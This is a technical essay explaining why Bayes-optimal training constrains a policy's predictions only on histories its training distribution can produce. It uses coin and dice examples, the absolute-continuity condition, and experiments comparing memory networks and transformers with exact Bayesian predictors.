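# Why Bayes-optimality leaves a trained policy unconstrained on zero-probability tasks

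## What training on a distribution of tasks rewards

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps everything a system has observed and done so far to its next prediction or action. Training adjusts the rule to improve its score on the situations that training generates. For a broad class of methods, training in theory ends at a Bayes-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy has a better average score over the training tasks. Because the average covers only those tasks, policies that behave quite differently in a situation the tasks never generate can all be optimal.

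Suppose a learner driver practises only at junctions where the signal shows red or green. The learner could be following the rule "stop on red, otherwise drive on" or the rule "drive on green, otherwise stop". Both produce the same behaviour in every lesson, so an instructor who sees only the lessons cannot tell which rule the learner has picked up. If a power failure leaves a signal dark, a learner following the first rule will drive through the junction, while one following the second will stop.

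Deployed systems do encounter dark traffic signals. In December 2025 a blackout put out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, and the robotaxi company Waymo suspended its service after cars stopped in the road (Fortune, *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout*, 2025). According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. The company attributes the delays to a backlog of requests for confirmation. Because Waymo's engineers had planned for dark signals, the blackout is not an example of a policy that training left open. But it shows that deployment brings conditions absent from ordinary days, and good average performance on ordinary days is little evidence of how a system will handle them. Floods are another such condition.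 In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again when cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*, 2026).

### The training loop

Developers who want a flexible system usually train it on many tasks, so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. Researchers call this meta-learning. The version that matters here uses a network with a memory, and Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set it out as a loop of four steps:

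1. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Draw a task at random from the task distribution.
3. Generate an episode from that task, for example a sequence of observations.
4. Score the network's predictions on the episode, and adjust its weights slightly in the direction that improves the score.

The training loop never gives the network a task label. The score depends only on the observations and the network's outputs, and the same weights are used for every task. The network must therefore get any information about the current task from the episode so far.

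Suppose a trainer has two dice, one fair and one loaded to show a six half the time and the other faces equally often. The trainer picks one by a fair coin toss, rolls it repeatedly, and scores a forecast made before each roll. A policy without memory can do no better than forecast a six with probability 1/3 every time, the average of 1/6 and 1/2. A policy with memory can do better by using the earlier rolls. If the first roll is a six, the probability that the die is loaded rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the best forecast of another six is 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/6 = 5/12. If the first roll is anything else, the probability that the die is loaded falls to 3/8, and the best forecast of a six falls to 7/24. Nobody has to program this arithmetic into the network, because a network that behaves as if it were doing the arithmetic has a lower average loss than one that does not, and the fourth step of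 the loop pushes the weights toward that behavior.

In-context learning is the same process in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay frozen, with the prompt serving as the memory. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, describe the loop for this case: draw a type of task, such as linear regression; draw a function of that type; generate pairs of inputs and noisy outputs from it; and end the prompt with an input whose output the model has to supply. Nobody can write down the task distribution for a language model trained on text from the internet. Genewein and colleagues describe such models as *implicitly* meta-trained on samples from an unknown and complicated distribution of data sources.

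### Definitions and notation

Write $\tau$ for a task and $\mu(\tau)$ for the probability that the loop draws it. The function $\mu$ is the task distribution, and its values add up to one:

$$\sum_\tau \mu(\tau) = 1.$$

A history is everything the policy has observed and done so far in an episode. For a pure predictor, a policy whose outputs are predictions, it is just the string of past observations:

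$$h = (x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t).$$

Each task gives every history some probability $P(h \mid \tau)$. Averaging these over the tasks, with weights $\mu$, yields the mixture distribution $M$, the probability that a randomly drawn training episode begins with $h$:

$$M(h) = \sum_\tau \mu(\tau)\, P(h \mid \tau).$$

With a continuous range of tasks, an integral replaces the sum.

The posterior predictive is the forecast of the next observation $x$ that averages the tasks' own forecasts, each weighted by the probability of the task given the history:

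$$M(x \mid h) = \sum_\tau \mu(\tau \mid h)\, P(x \mid \tau, h), \qquad \mu(\tau \mid h) = \frac{\mu(\tau)\, P(h \mid \tau)}{M(h)}.$$

The 5/12 above is a posterior predictive. In this formula $\mu$ serves as the Bayesian prior, though it describes how often the training process draws each task rather than anyone's belief.

A policy $\pi$ is Bayes-optimal if it achieves the lowest possible expected loss when $\mu$ supplies the tasks:

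$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_\pi \sum_\tau \mu(\tau)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss of } \pi \text{ on an episode from } \tau\big].$$

For a policy that acts and collects rewards, the criterion is highest expected return instead of lowest expected loss. Its actions also affect what it observes next, and therefore its histories.

### Why the loop leads to the posterior predictive

The usual score for a predictor is the log loss, $-\log \pi(x \mid h)$, where $x$ is the observation that came next. The loss is small when the predictor gave that observation a high probability, and it grows without limit as the probability goes to zero. The central result about the loop is that the predictor that minimises the expected log loss is the posterior predictive (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*).

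The argument is short. Added up over an episode, the log losses equal $-\log \pi(x_{1:T})$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the whole sequence. The task's name does not appear in that expression, so averaging over tasks and then over their episodes is the same as averaging over sequences drawn from $M$. The average then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[-\log \pi(x_{1:T})\big] = H(M) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \,\|\, \pi).$$

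The first term, the entropy of $M$, measures how unpredictable the episodes are and does not depend on $\pi$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the excess loss. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\pi$ gives every sequence the same probability as $M$. A predictor that matches $M$ on whole sequences must also match its forecasts $M(x \mid h)$ after every history $h$ that can occur. A history with $M(h) = 0$ has no weight in the average.

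The same logic applies to other losses, but the optimal answer takes a different form. Wakayama and Suzuki show that under squared loss, the optimal in-context predictor returns the posterior mean, which is the average of the possible answers weighted by the posterior probability of the functions that produce them.

The theorem applies to a trained network if some setting of the weights represents the minimiser (realizability) and if training reaches the minimum, given enough sampled episodes. Ortega and colleagues call this second assumption "very strong", and even with both granted, they state that the network matches the mixture only for the most probable sequences. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) cite tests in which leading large language models systematically violated a property that Bayesian prediction must have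 when the order of the data carries no information. They reasonably interpret this to mean that the theory describes the optimum and that these models have not reached it.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a predictor can be nearly optimal on average and still do badly on a rare task. If its excess loss is at most $\eta$ bits, its extra squared prediction error, averaged over tasks drawn from $\mu$, is at most about $0.7\,\eta$. On a particular task $\tau$, however, this extra error can be of order $\eta / \mu(\tau)$, which is far larger when $\tau$ is rare. The paper's construction shows why. Suppose a task always produces one fixed binary sequence, whose opening stretch has probability 1/1,000 under $M$, and the predictor is altered to guess fifty-fifty on the next ten steps of that sequence. Only one training episode in a thousand reaches those steps, and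 each guess adds at most one bit of loss. The average loss therefore rises by at most a hundredth of a bit, which a developer watching the average would hardly notice, even though the predictor is guessing at all ten steps whenever it faces this task.

As $\mu(\tau)$ shrinks towards zero, this guarantee for the single task becomes useless. However, a policy can still be constrained on a task of probability zero.

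### Impossible tasks and impossible histories

The support of a distribution over discrete histories is the set of histories with positive probability. For continuous observations, it is the smallest closed set with probability one. A history outside the support of the training distribution is off-support. A task with probability zero can still produce histories that are in the support, as in the example of the two dice.

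A third die that always lands on six and is never used in training has task probability zero. Both training dice can produce any run of sixes, so every history the third die generates, up to the length of the training episodes, still has positive probability under $M$. Optimality therefore fixes the policy's forecast on each of these histories. After five sixes, the policy must put the chance of another at about 0.499, and with longer runs its forecast approaches 1/2, the loaded die's chance of a six, although the true chance is 1.

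Suppose a ten-sided die comes up seven. Neither training die can roll a seven, so $M(h) = 0$, and the formula for the posterior divides zero by zero. Optimality therefore does not constrain the next forecast. The same is true for a history of familiar rolls that is longer than any training episode.

When the task distribution is continuous, probability zero is even weaker evidence that a task is new. If the trainer draws a coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1, every exact value, such as 0.2, has probability zero. Genewein and colleagues do not count a coin with that bias as a substantially new task, because a predictor trained on the whole range already contains the behaviour needed to predict it.

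### What decides when the loss does not

A network returns an output for any input of the right format. Genewein and colleagues point out that it returns a forecast even when the code for a symbol is replaced by an arbitrary vector that matches no symbol. So the policy also acts on off-support histories, where something other than the loss determines what it does.

The name for that something is inductive bias: whatever in the architecture, the initialisation or the optimiser makes training prefer one solution among equally good ones. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the general idea with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Most people continue with 5. The polynomial $t^4 - 10t^3 + 35t^2 - 49t + 24$ also gives 1, 2, 3, 4 for the first four values of $t$, and then 29. The data cannot choose between the two rules, and a preference for simple ones can. (Ortega and colleagues use "inductive bias" for the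 task distribution as well. The narrower sense is more useful here, because it separates what the loss fixes from what it leaves over.)

The bias is visible even in very small models. Suppose a model predicts $w_1 a + w_2 b$ from two inputs and is trained on a single example with $a = b = 1$ and target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method of adjusting weights, changes both weights equally here because the two inputs are equal. It stops at (1, 1) if it starts at (0, 0), and at (2.5, −0.5) if it starts at (3, 0). Both models have zero loss, but because they started from different weights, the first returns 1 for the input $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and the second returns 2.5.

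In large networks the sources of bias interact, and theory has no general formula for the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists a training algorithm's implicit preference as one of the organising questions of deep learning theory. For a simplified transformer with limits on the size of its weights, Wakayama and Suzuki bound how far the trained model can drift from the Bayes-optimal predictor when the inputs shift, with a penalty that grows in proportion to the shift. But their guarantee depends on assumptions about the network that are not part of the definition of optimality. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues state that outside the training distribution a network may deviate arbitrarily from the exact Bayesian predictor, and that its architecture's inductive biases govern what it does.

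People usually describe a well-trained policy as Bayes-optimal without specifying where that description stops applying. This leaves unclear what "optimal" means for a history that training never produces.

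## Predicting coin tosses: what the loss fixes and what it leaves free

Coin tosses make a good example because every history is a short string of heads and tails, and readers can check the numbers with a calculator. The policy is a predictor that outputs a probability of heads before each toss. The trainer scores each prediction by log loss with natural logarithms, so losses are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

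### The excess loss, history by history

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence appeared above as the excess loss over whole episodes. It compares any two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

This is the average extra log loss from forecasting $q$ when the outcomes follow $p$. It is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to an outcome that $p$ can produce. For a fair coin and a forecast of 0.8 for heads, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 nats per toss.

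The excess loss over an episode splits into divergences of this kind, one for each history. A predictor's probability for a whole episode is the product of its forecasts along the way, and the same is true of the mixture distribution $M$. The logarithm turns the products into sums:

$$\log \frac{M(x_{1:T})}{\pi(x_{1:T})} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{M(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

Now average both sides over training episodes. For each toss, the average runs over the histories $h$ that can come before it, each with weight $M(h)$, and then over the toss itself, which follows $M(\cdot \mid h)$. The inner average is a KL divergence, so

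$$\text{excess loss} = \sum_{h:\, M(h) > 0} M(h)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h)\big),$$

where the sum covers every history shorter than a full episode, including the empty one. Each term multiplies how often training produces a history by how far the policy's forecast after it lies from the posterior predictive. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, derive the same expression for inputs of any kind.

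Suppose the trainer picks one of two coins with equal probability, one landing heads with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, and tosses it twice. A policy that always forecasts 0.5 is correct before the first toss, so the empty history adds no excess loss. The posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.58 after a head and 0.42 after a tail, and in both cases its divergence from 0.5 is about 0.013 nats. Each of these two histories has weight 1/2, so the excess loss is about 0.013 nats per episode.

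No term in the sum can be negative, so the excess loss is zero only if the policy matches the posterior predictive after every history with positive probability. A history with $M(h) = 0$ adds no term to the sum, so any forecast after it is optimal.

### A unique optimum with free forecasts

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) seem to contradict this in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*. They conclude from the same divergence that the Bayesian mixture is "the unique optimal predictor in expectation".

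The conflict disappears because "predictor" in their paper means a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to each whole string. The joint distribution that minimises the loss is indeed unique. They compute forecasts from it by division, $M(x \mid h) = M(hx)/M(h)$, a ratio they define only where $M(h) > 0$. But a policy in use has to output a number after every history. If the joint probability of $h$ is zero, every continuation of $h$ also has probability zero, because zero times any forecast is zero. So two policies can make opposite forecasts after $h$ and still have the same joint distribution and the same loss.

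Other authors state this exception explicitly. In *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) study transformers trained on simulated datasets and prove that the minimiser is unique "up to null sets", meaning that two minimisers can differ only on a set of inputs with probability zero. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) consider models that generate text symbol by symbol. They point out that the joint distribution determines a unique set of forecasts only if every finite opening of a text has positive probability, and they call the lack of uniqueness functional non-identifiability.

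Ortega and colleagues avoid the difficulty for single tasks by requiring each task to specify a forecast after every history. This does not solve the problem for the mixture, because after a history that no task can produce, the posterior weights needed to average the tasks' forecasts are undefined.

### A missing coin that training still covers

The policy trained on the coins with heads probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 can be tested on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.95. As with the die that always lands on six, the trainer never uses this coin, but the training coins can produce any string of heads and tails, so optimality fixes every forecast up to the length of the training episodes.

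The forecasts are easy to compute. A head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 7/3, and a tail multiplies them by 3/7, so only the number of heads minus the number of tails matters. Call this difference $d$. Then

$$M(\text{heads} \mid h) = 0.3 + 0.4\,w, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + (3/7)^d},$$

where $w$ is the posterior probability of the 0.7 coin. The forecast starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.58 after one head, 0.638 after two and 0.671 after three. After ten heads it is 0.6999. It can never exceed 0.7, because it is an average of 0.3 and 0.7.

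In the long run, the policy therefore forecasts about 0.7 for a coin whose true probability is 0.95. Its expected excess log loss is 0.95 log(0.95/0.7) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.3), or about 0.20 nats per toss, and more tosses do not reduce this loss.

A policy could respond to the excess of heads with a higher forecast, but it would then no longer be optimal. Suppose it forecasts 0.95 after ten heads in a row. About 1.4% of training episodes begin that way, nearly all of them from the 0.7 coin, and on those the divergence is about 0.32 nats, so the change adds roughly 0.005 nats to the training loss. Training therefore penalizes the forecast that would be right for the test coin.

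The forecast approaches 0.7 rather than 0.3 because, as the tosses accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the training task with the smallest KL divergence from the true source. Here the divergence is 0.20 nats per toss for the 0.7 coin and 0.96 for the 0.3 coin. The gap is 0.76, so the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin roughly double with each toss on average. The posterior ends up with almost all its probability on the closest task, even if that task is a poor match. Müller and colleagues show how this can make a forecast worse as data come in. Their training coins have heads probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, and the test coin is fair. With no data the forecast is 0.45, an error of 0.05. After a few tosses the average forecast is close to the correct 0.5, but it then continues towards 0.6, where the error is twice the initial one.

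Unlike 0.95, the fair coin's probability of heads lies between those of the training coins, so some weighted average of the training tasks gives the right answer. However, the posterior does not converge to those weights. *A Research Question*, a short online note, considers the symmetrical version, with training coins of 1/3 and 2/3 and a test sequence that is half heads. Equal weights would give exactly 1/2. The note's general argument, that the posterior contracts to the closest component, needs a correction in this example because the two components are equally close. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 coin and each tail halves them, so with a fair test coin the posterior keeps fluctuating. After 100 tosses, the counts of heads and tails typically differ by about eight, which corresponds to odds of 256 to 1 for one of the coins, and later tosses can reverse which coin is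 favoured. The optimal forecast is usually near 1/3 or 2/3 and rarely near 1/2.

"Closest" is measured over the whole history, including parts the policy does not have to predict. Kobialka and colleagues construct a case in which the inputs and outputs all follow bell curves of the same width. In one version, the true inputs and outputs both centre on 0. Training task A has inputs centred on 2.45 and outputs centred on 0, while training task B has inputs centred on 0 and outputs centred on 2. The trainer scores only the output forecasts, and task A would get those exactly right. But the divergence from the truth is 3 nats for A and 2 nats for B, so the posterior concentrates on B and the optimal output forecast ends up centred on 2. Kobialka and colleagues prove that this kind of error can be arbitrarily large, so a policy can be far off on a missing task even when one of its training tasks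 would have supplied the right answers.

### A missing coin that training cannot produce

Suppose the training coins are instead one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, again equally likely, and the test coin is fair. Before the first toss, the optimal forecast for heads is 1/2. After a head it is 1, since only the always-heads coin could have produced that toss in training, and after a tail it is 0.

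A fair coin soon produces a history containing both faces, which neither training coin can do. Of the $2^n$ equally likely outcomes of $n$ fair tosses, only two are all heads or all tails. The history is therefore off-support with probability

$$1 - \frac{2}{2^n} = 1 - 2^{1-n},$$

which is 1/2 after two tosses, 15/16 after five and about 0.998 after ten. From then on, any forecast is optimal.

Here are the forecasts of heads that four policies make after two histories. All four start by forecasting 1/2 and achieve the lowest possible training loss.

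| Policy | After heads, heads | After heads, tails, tails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first toss | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat the latest toss | 1 | 0 |
| Forecast the share of heads so far | 1 | 1/3 |
| Forecast 1/2 once both faces have appeared | 1 | 1/2 |

These policies would score the same even on unlimited training data, but they can differ a great deal on other coins. If a coin strictly alternates, predicting a repeat of the latest toss is wrong every time after the first toss, while predicting a repeat of the first toss is right half the time.

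On the fair coin, all four give the second face probability zero just before it first appears, as every optimal policy must, so the log loss for that toss is infinite. Optimality determines this forecast because the history before it is still in the support, and leaves the forecasts free only from the next toss onward.

A real network cannot output exactly 0 or 1, so it only approaches these optima. But no training episode contains a forecast after the sequence heads, tails, tails, so that forecast contributes nothing to the gradient. It changes during training only because the network uses the same weights for other histories.

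Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks, identical except for the random seed, to output 0 for the input 0 and 1 for the input 1. All of them learned this. On inputs between 0 and 1, which never occurred in training, the networks gave different answers depending on the seed. When Müller and colleagues added a little random noise to the training inputs, the networks' answers on these inputs became much more consistent, because the inputs now had positive probability density. They recommend enlarging the training data in this way wherever possible, though with continuous observations even a distribution that covers everything leaves some questions open. They also note that the boundary of the support depends somewhat on the network. If its architecture forces it to treat an unfamiliar input exactly like a familiar one, its behaviour on the familiar input carries over.

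### Three meanings of "zero-probability task"

Besides these two cases there is the coin drawn from a continuous range. Genewein and colleagues used this set-up in their 2025 experiments: they trained networks on sequences of 100 tosses from coins with uniformly random biases, and one of their targets was a single coin with bias 0.2. The optimal predictor for the training distribution is Laplace's rule, which forecasts heads with probability

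$$\frac{\text{number of heads} + 1}{\text{number of tosses} + 2}.$$

After 20 heads in 100 tosses the rule gives 21/102, or about 0.206.

| What "probability zero" means | Training coins | Test coin | Can training produce the test histories? | Optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single point under a continuous prior | Any bias from 0 to 1, uniformly | 0.2 | Yes | Fixed, approaches 0.2 |
| A missing task whose histories overlap the training ones | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.95 | Yes | Fixed, approaches 0.7 |
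| A missing task whose histories leave the support | Always heads or always tails | Fair | Only until both faces have appeared | Free once both faces have appeared |

The extra loss on a missing task differs accordingly. On a sequence with 20 heads in 100 tosses, Laplace's rule loses about 2.3 nats more in total than a predictor that knows the bias, and this gap grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. On a sequence with 95 heads in 100 tosses, the policy trained on the 0.3 and 0.7 coins loses about 21 nats more than a predictor that knows the bias is 0.95, and this gap grows in proportion to the length.

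### The exact condition: absolute continuity

The condition that separates the fair coin from the other two test coins is called *absolute continuity*. A distribution $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $M$ if every event with probability zero under $M$ also has probability zero under $Q$. For finite strings of coin tosses, this means that training can produce every history that the test task can produce.

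If the condition holds for every history after which the policy must make a forecast, all Bayes-optimal policies behave identically on the test task. If it fails, some history has positive probability under the test task but zero probability in training, and two Bayes-optimal policies can make different forecasts after that history. The condition can hold even if training also covers histories that the test task never produces.

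Economists arrived at the same condition while studying a different problem. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players in an infinitely repeated game who start with beliefs about their opponents' strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. Kalai and Lehrer prove that if the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the opponents actually chose, the players eventually predict the course of the game accurately. In a simple version of the requirement, each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they assign positive probability to the opponents' actual strategies.

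In the language of training, a grain of truth means that the test task has positive probability, $\mu(\tau) > 0$. This guarantees absolute continuity, since the task is one of the components of the mixture:

$$M(h) \geq \mu(\tau)\, P(h \mid \tau).$$

If the left side is zero, $P(h \mid \tau)$ must be zero as well. Genewein and colleagues (2023) take logarithms of the inequality and find that the mixture's total extra loss, compared with a predictor that is given the task, is at most $\log(1/\mu(\tau))$. For the 0.7 coin, which has weight 1/2, this bound is 0.69 nats over an episode of any length.

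The converse is false, because the 0.95 coin has no grain of truth in the training distribution, yet its finite histories are absolutely continuous with respect to that distribution. Absolute continuity on finite histories fixes the forecasts but does not guarantee that they are accurate. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem gets accuracy from a stronger condition, absolute continuity over entire infinite sequences. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) trace the theorem to an older result by Blackwell and Dubins, which requires this condition. The 0.95 coin does not meet it, because its long-run share of heads is 0.95 with probability one, and that event has probability zero under the mixture of 0.3 and 0.7 coins.

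Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, call the assumption "quite innocuous" for finitely repeated games, because it only ensures that players can apply Bayes' rule. They consider it much stronger for infinitely repeated games, where it also concerns events that nobody could observe in finite time. A trained policy only faces finite histories, so the weaker version is the relevant one here. But even this version is innocuous only when outcomes within each training task are partly random. If the training coins always land heads or always land tails, the assumption fails as soon as a sequence contains both.

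Passing the infinite version of the test is sufficient but not necessary for accurate forecasts. A coin with bias 0.2 fails it too under a uniform prior over biases, because that prior gives probability zero to a long-run share of heads of exactly 0.2. The forecasts from Laplace's rule still converge to 0.2, because the prior gives positive probability to every small interval around 0.2, and nearby biases give nearly the same forecasts. The 0.95 coin has no training coins that close, since the nearest one's bias is 0.25 away.

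### When the probability is small but not zero

The line between zero and positive probability is sharp only for a policy with exactly zero excess loss. Suppose the excess loss is a small number $\varepsilon$ and a history has probability $p$ under $M$. No term in the decomposition can be larger than the whole sum, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h)\big) \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

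An excess loss of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ nats is excellent for most purposes. If $p = 0.1$, the divergence is at most 0.01 nats, so when the correct forecast is 0.5, the policy's forecast must lie between about 0.43 and 0.57. If $p = 0.000001$, the divergence can be as large as 1,000 nats. When the correct forecast is 0.5, the policy could then forecast heads with a probability that has more than 800 zeros after the decimal point and still have an excess loss of 0.001 nats.

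Less extreme errors can also cause trouble. Forecasting 0.001 instead of 0.5 adds 2.8 nats to the expected loss at a history. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 nats, the policy can make this error at any single history with a probability below about 0.00036. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to all the policy's errors together, but each error is weighted by the probability of its history, so the policy could instead make the same error at about 360 histories that each have probability one in a million. Li and Teng's warning about rare tasks uses the same calculation, but divides $\varepsilon$ by the probability of a task instead of a history.

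Reizinger and colleagues apply the idea to in-context learning. Their training texts come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which emit symbols as they move between unseen states. Earlier work had proved that a predictor matching this mixture exactly learns tasks from examples in its prompt. Reizinger and colleagues prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, and any sufficiently long prompt, another predictor within $\varepsilon$ of the mixture gives a different answer from the one the examples call for. They call this $\varepsilon$-non-identifiability. The theorem allows a different predictor for each prompt length and does not establish how often training would find one. They acknowledge that in practice even fairly small transformers with imperfect losses learn in context. They attribute this to inductive biases that favour predictors that learn in context among the many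 with nearly equal losses.

With finite training data, the loss can also leave predictions free after histories that have positive probability. If each of $n$ independent episodes shows a given history with probability $p$, the chance that none of them does is $(1 - p)^n$. For $p = 0.1$ and 100 episodes, this is about 1 in 38,000. For $p = 0.000001$ and a million episodes, it is 37%. When no episode shows the history, the sampled loss doesn't depend on the prediction made after it, just as if the history had probability zero. Müller and colleagues make this point about networks in general, and one of their tests shows the effect clearly. Their transformer stayed close to the exact posterior forecast on data that were likely under the training distribution. As they made the data less likely, it copied the nearest example instead, although the data stayed within the support of that distribution.

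*A Research Question* further argues that training leaves the continuation of a longer prompt underdetermined because the prompt is less probable. This is false for an exactly optimal policy, and for other policies the probability of one particular string exaggerates the problem. Any specific string of 100 tosses is extremely rare, but a network that has learned that only the counts matter can draw on every training episode with a similar count. With the note's coins, which land heads with probability 1/3 and 2/3, about one episode in 4,500 has exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses, which is plenty for a large training run.

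Histories typical of the 0.95 coin are much rarer in training. With training coins of 0.3 and 0.7, only about one episode in five billion has 95 or more heads in 100 tosses, and a run of a billion episodes has an 82% chance of containing none. Exact optimality still requires a forecast of 0.7 after such a history. In practice, a network has to learn from shorter and less lopsided histories, and it reaches 0.7 only if it extrapolates from them as Bayes' rule would. Only experiments can show whether it does, so *Learning Source Structure* (2026) uses the exact Bayesian forecast as a reference for testing trained transformers and does not assume that they match it.

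## Memory networks tested on and off their training sequences

To test whether networks match the exact forecasts, researchers train them on tasks for which a formula gives the posterior predictive, then feed the same observations to the network and the formula. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* with ten prediction tasks and four tasks in which the system also chooses actions.

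### Agreement on ordinary sequences

Each episode lasts 20 steps. At the start, the trainer draws a hidden parameter from a fixed prior, and every observation in the episode depends on it. Of the ten tasks, three use a coin, three use a three-sided die, two use numbers from an exponential distribution, and two use numbers from a normal distribution with an unknown mean. In every task, a few running totals, such as the counts of heads and tails for a coin, are enough to compute the exact forecast.

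The networks were recurrent, meaning that they read one observation at a time and carry a fixed-length list of numbers, the memory state, from each step to the next. Mikulik and colleagues used a common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). They trained ten per task from different random initial weights and measured the distance between the exact forecasts and the network's:

$$d = \frac{1}{500} \sum_{k=1}^{500} \sum_{t=1}^{20} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t^{\text{exact}} \,\|\, \pi_t^{\text{network}}\big).$$

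The inner sum adds the divergences within one test episode, and the outer sum averages over 500 episodes. If the test episodes come from the training tasks, $d$ estimates the excess loss. Mikulik and colleagues found the trained networks "virtually indistinguishable" from the exact predictors. Training runs that differed early on ended with nearly the same forecasts.

The networks matched the exact predictor less closely in their memory states than in their forecasts. An exact coin predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because the counts are equal. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that their networks often keep such histories separate, since the loss does not reward merging them. Two memory states that lead to the same forecasts for 20 steps could lead to different ones later.

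The comparison also depends on which sequences the researchers sample. One of the coin tasks uses a prior under which heads come up only one time in six on average. A run of 19 heads then has a probability of 1 in 42,504, and the exact forecast of another head is 0.8. A sample of 500 episodes has about a 1% chance of including this run, so if a network forecast 0.1 after it, the test would almost certainly miss the error. With coins, a researcher could check all of the roughly one million histories shorter than 20 tosses. This is impossible in larger problems, and Mikulik and colleagues write that "the main difficulty" in scaling up their method is finding reference sequences that cover enough of the possible experience.

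More recent tests on transformers give similar results for ordinary sequences. In *Learning Source Structure*, a transformer trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 loses about 0.002 bits more than the exact predictor over 256 predictions, and one trained on uniformly random biases shows no measurable gap. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) had a coin-trained transformer continue the same prompt many times and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. After a prompt with 5 ones in 32 tosses, these shares were spread out much like the exact posterior over the coin's bias.

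*Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) compares transformers with an exact predictor on a harder, richer set of related tasks. The transformers consistently did worse than the exact predictor when the history left many tasks plausible.

### Coins that change without warning

In 2023 experiments, Genewein and colleagues used a coin that keeps one bias for a stretch of tosses and then switches to another. The predictor receives only the tosses, 256 per sequence, so it must infer whether a run of unexpected results is due to chance or a new bias. Exact Bayesian prediction usually takes too much computation here, because it requires averaging over a huge number of possible patterns of switching points. Two known algorithms compute it efficiently, each under its own assumption about where switches occur.

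Partition tree weighting (PTW) assumes that the sequence switches at its midpoint with probability 1/2. If it does, each half switches at its own midpoint with probability 1/2, and so on down to single tosses. Half of all sequences therefore have no switch, and a sequence of 256 tosses has four switches on average.

The other algorithm, LIN, allows a switch after any toss. The probability of a switch is 1/2 after the first toss of a segment, 1/4 after the second and 1/6 after the third, so a segment that has lasted a long time will probably continue.

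Genewein and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added stack memory, and transformers, each from ten random initialisations. They scored the networks by regret, the total extra log loss compared with an oracle that knows every bias and switching point. On 10,000 new sequences from the training distribution, the best run of every architecture was close to optimal, although the plain recurrent network was slightly worse on PTW data. On LIN data, every network from every initialisation matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly.

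### New switching patterns, familiar strings

The researchers then changed the distribution of switching points by drawing segment lengths uniformly between 1 and 256 until the segments filled the sequence. For the PTW-trained networks, nearly all the resulting tasks had zero probability in training. Under PTW, any sequence that switches must have a switch right after toss 128, and about 99% of the test sequences break this rule. PTW also restricts the other switching points. For example, a sequence can switch right after toss 100 only if it also switches right after tosses 64, 96, 104, 112 and 128.

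However, every string of heads and tails can occur in training. Half of the PTW sequences come from a single coin of unknown bias, which can produce any string of 256 tosses, and the LIN distribution also includes sequences without a switch. Every history up to the trained length therefore has positive probability, and the exact algorithm for the training distribution still gives the optimal forecast after it, whatever process generates the test sequences.

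The results fit this analysis. Networks trained on LIN data performed almost exactly like the LIN algorithm on the new sequences, and the architecture made little difference. Networks trained on PTW data did slightly better than the exact PTW algorithm, and those that had matched PTW most closely in training tended to do worst. PTW is optimal only for its own switching points, so a network can do better on other sequences by departing from it. Genewein and colleagues also trained networks directly on the uniform segment lengths. These networks beat LIN on that distribution, so even a perfect copy of LIN would be suboptimal there.

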